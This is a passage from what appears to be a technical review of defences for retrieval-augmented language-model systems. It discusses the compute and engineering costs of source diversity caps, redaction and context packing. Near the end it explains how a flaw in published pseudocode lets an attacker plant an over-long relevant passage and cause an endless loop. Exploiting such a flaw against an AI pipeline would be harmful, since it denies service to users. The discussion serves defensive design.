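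None of these device tests included an attacker or a packer with all three defences. The tests suggest that an operator of a slow device should first try to reduce the context budget and the number of model calls, because the similarity calculations take little compute by comparison.

### Engineering work

Palanisamy and colleagues rate the overhead of context-level privacy controls as "low-moderate". These controls include source diversity constraints and redaction, among others. The rating is a judgement, since they provide no measurements for it. They also note that studies rarely report energy use per question.

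Their rating is plausible for computing time but reflects little of the engineering work, which no study in this area appears to have measured. Developers have to record a reliable source for every document, store sentence positions and vectors, and update them when a document changes. They must also choose λ, the cap, the relevance floor and the maximum unit length, then test those settings on ordinary and attacked questions. Source records will probably take the most ongoing work, because suppliers change, websites move and someone has to decide which accounts share an owner.

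Small errors in the packing loop can create new weaknesses. In Peng and colleagues' printed pseudocode, the loop selects the passage with the highest gain and skips it if it does not fit, but never removes it from the candidates. The next round selects the same passage, so the loop never ends. An attacker could trigger this by planting a relevant passage longer than the budget. The packer above avoids the problem by checking which units fit before comparing their scores.
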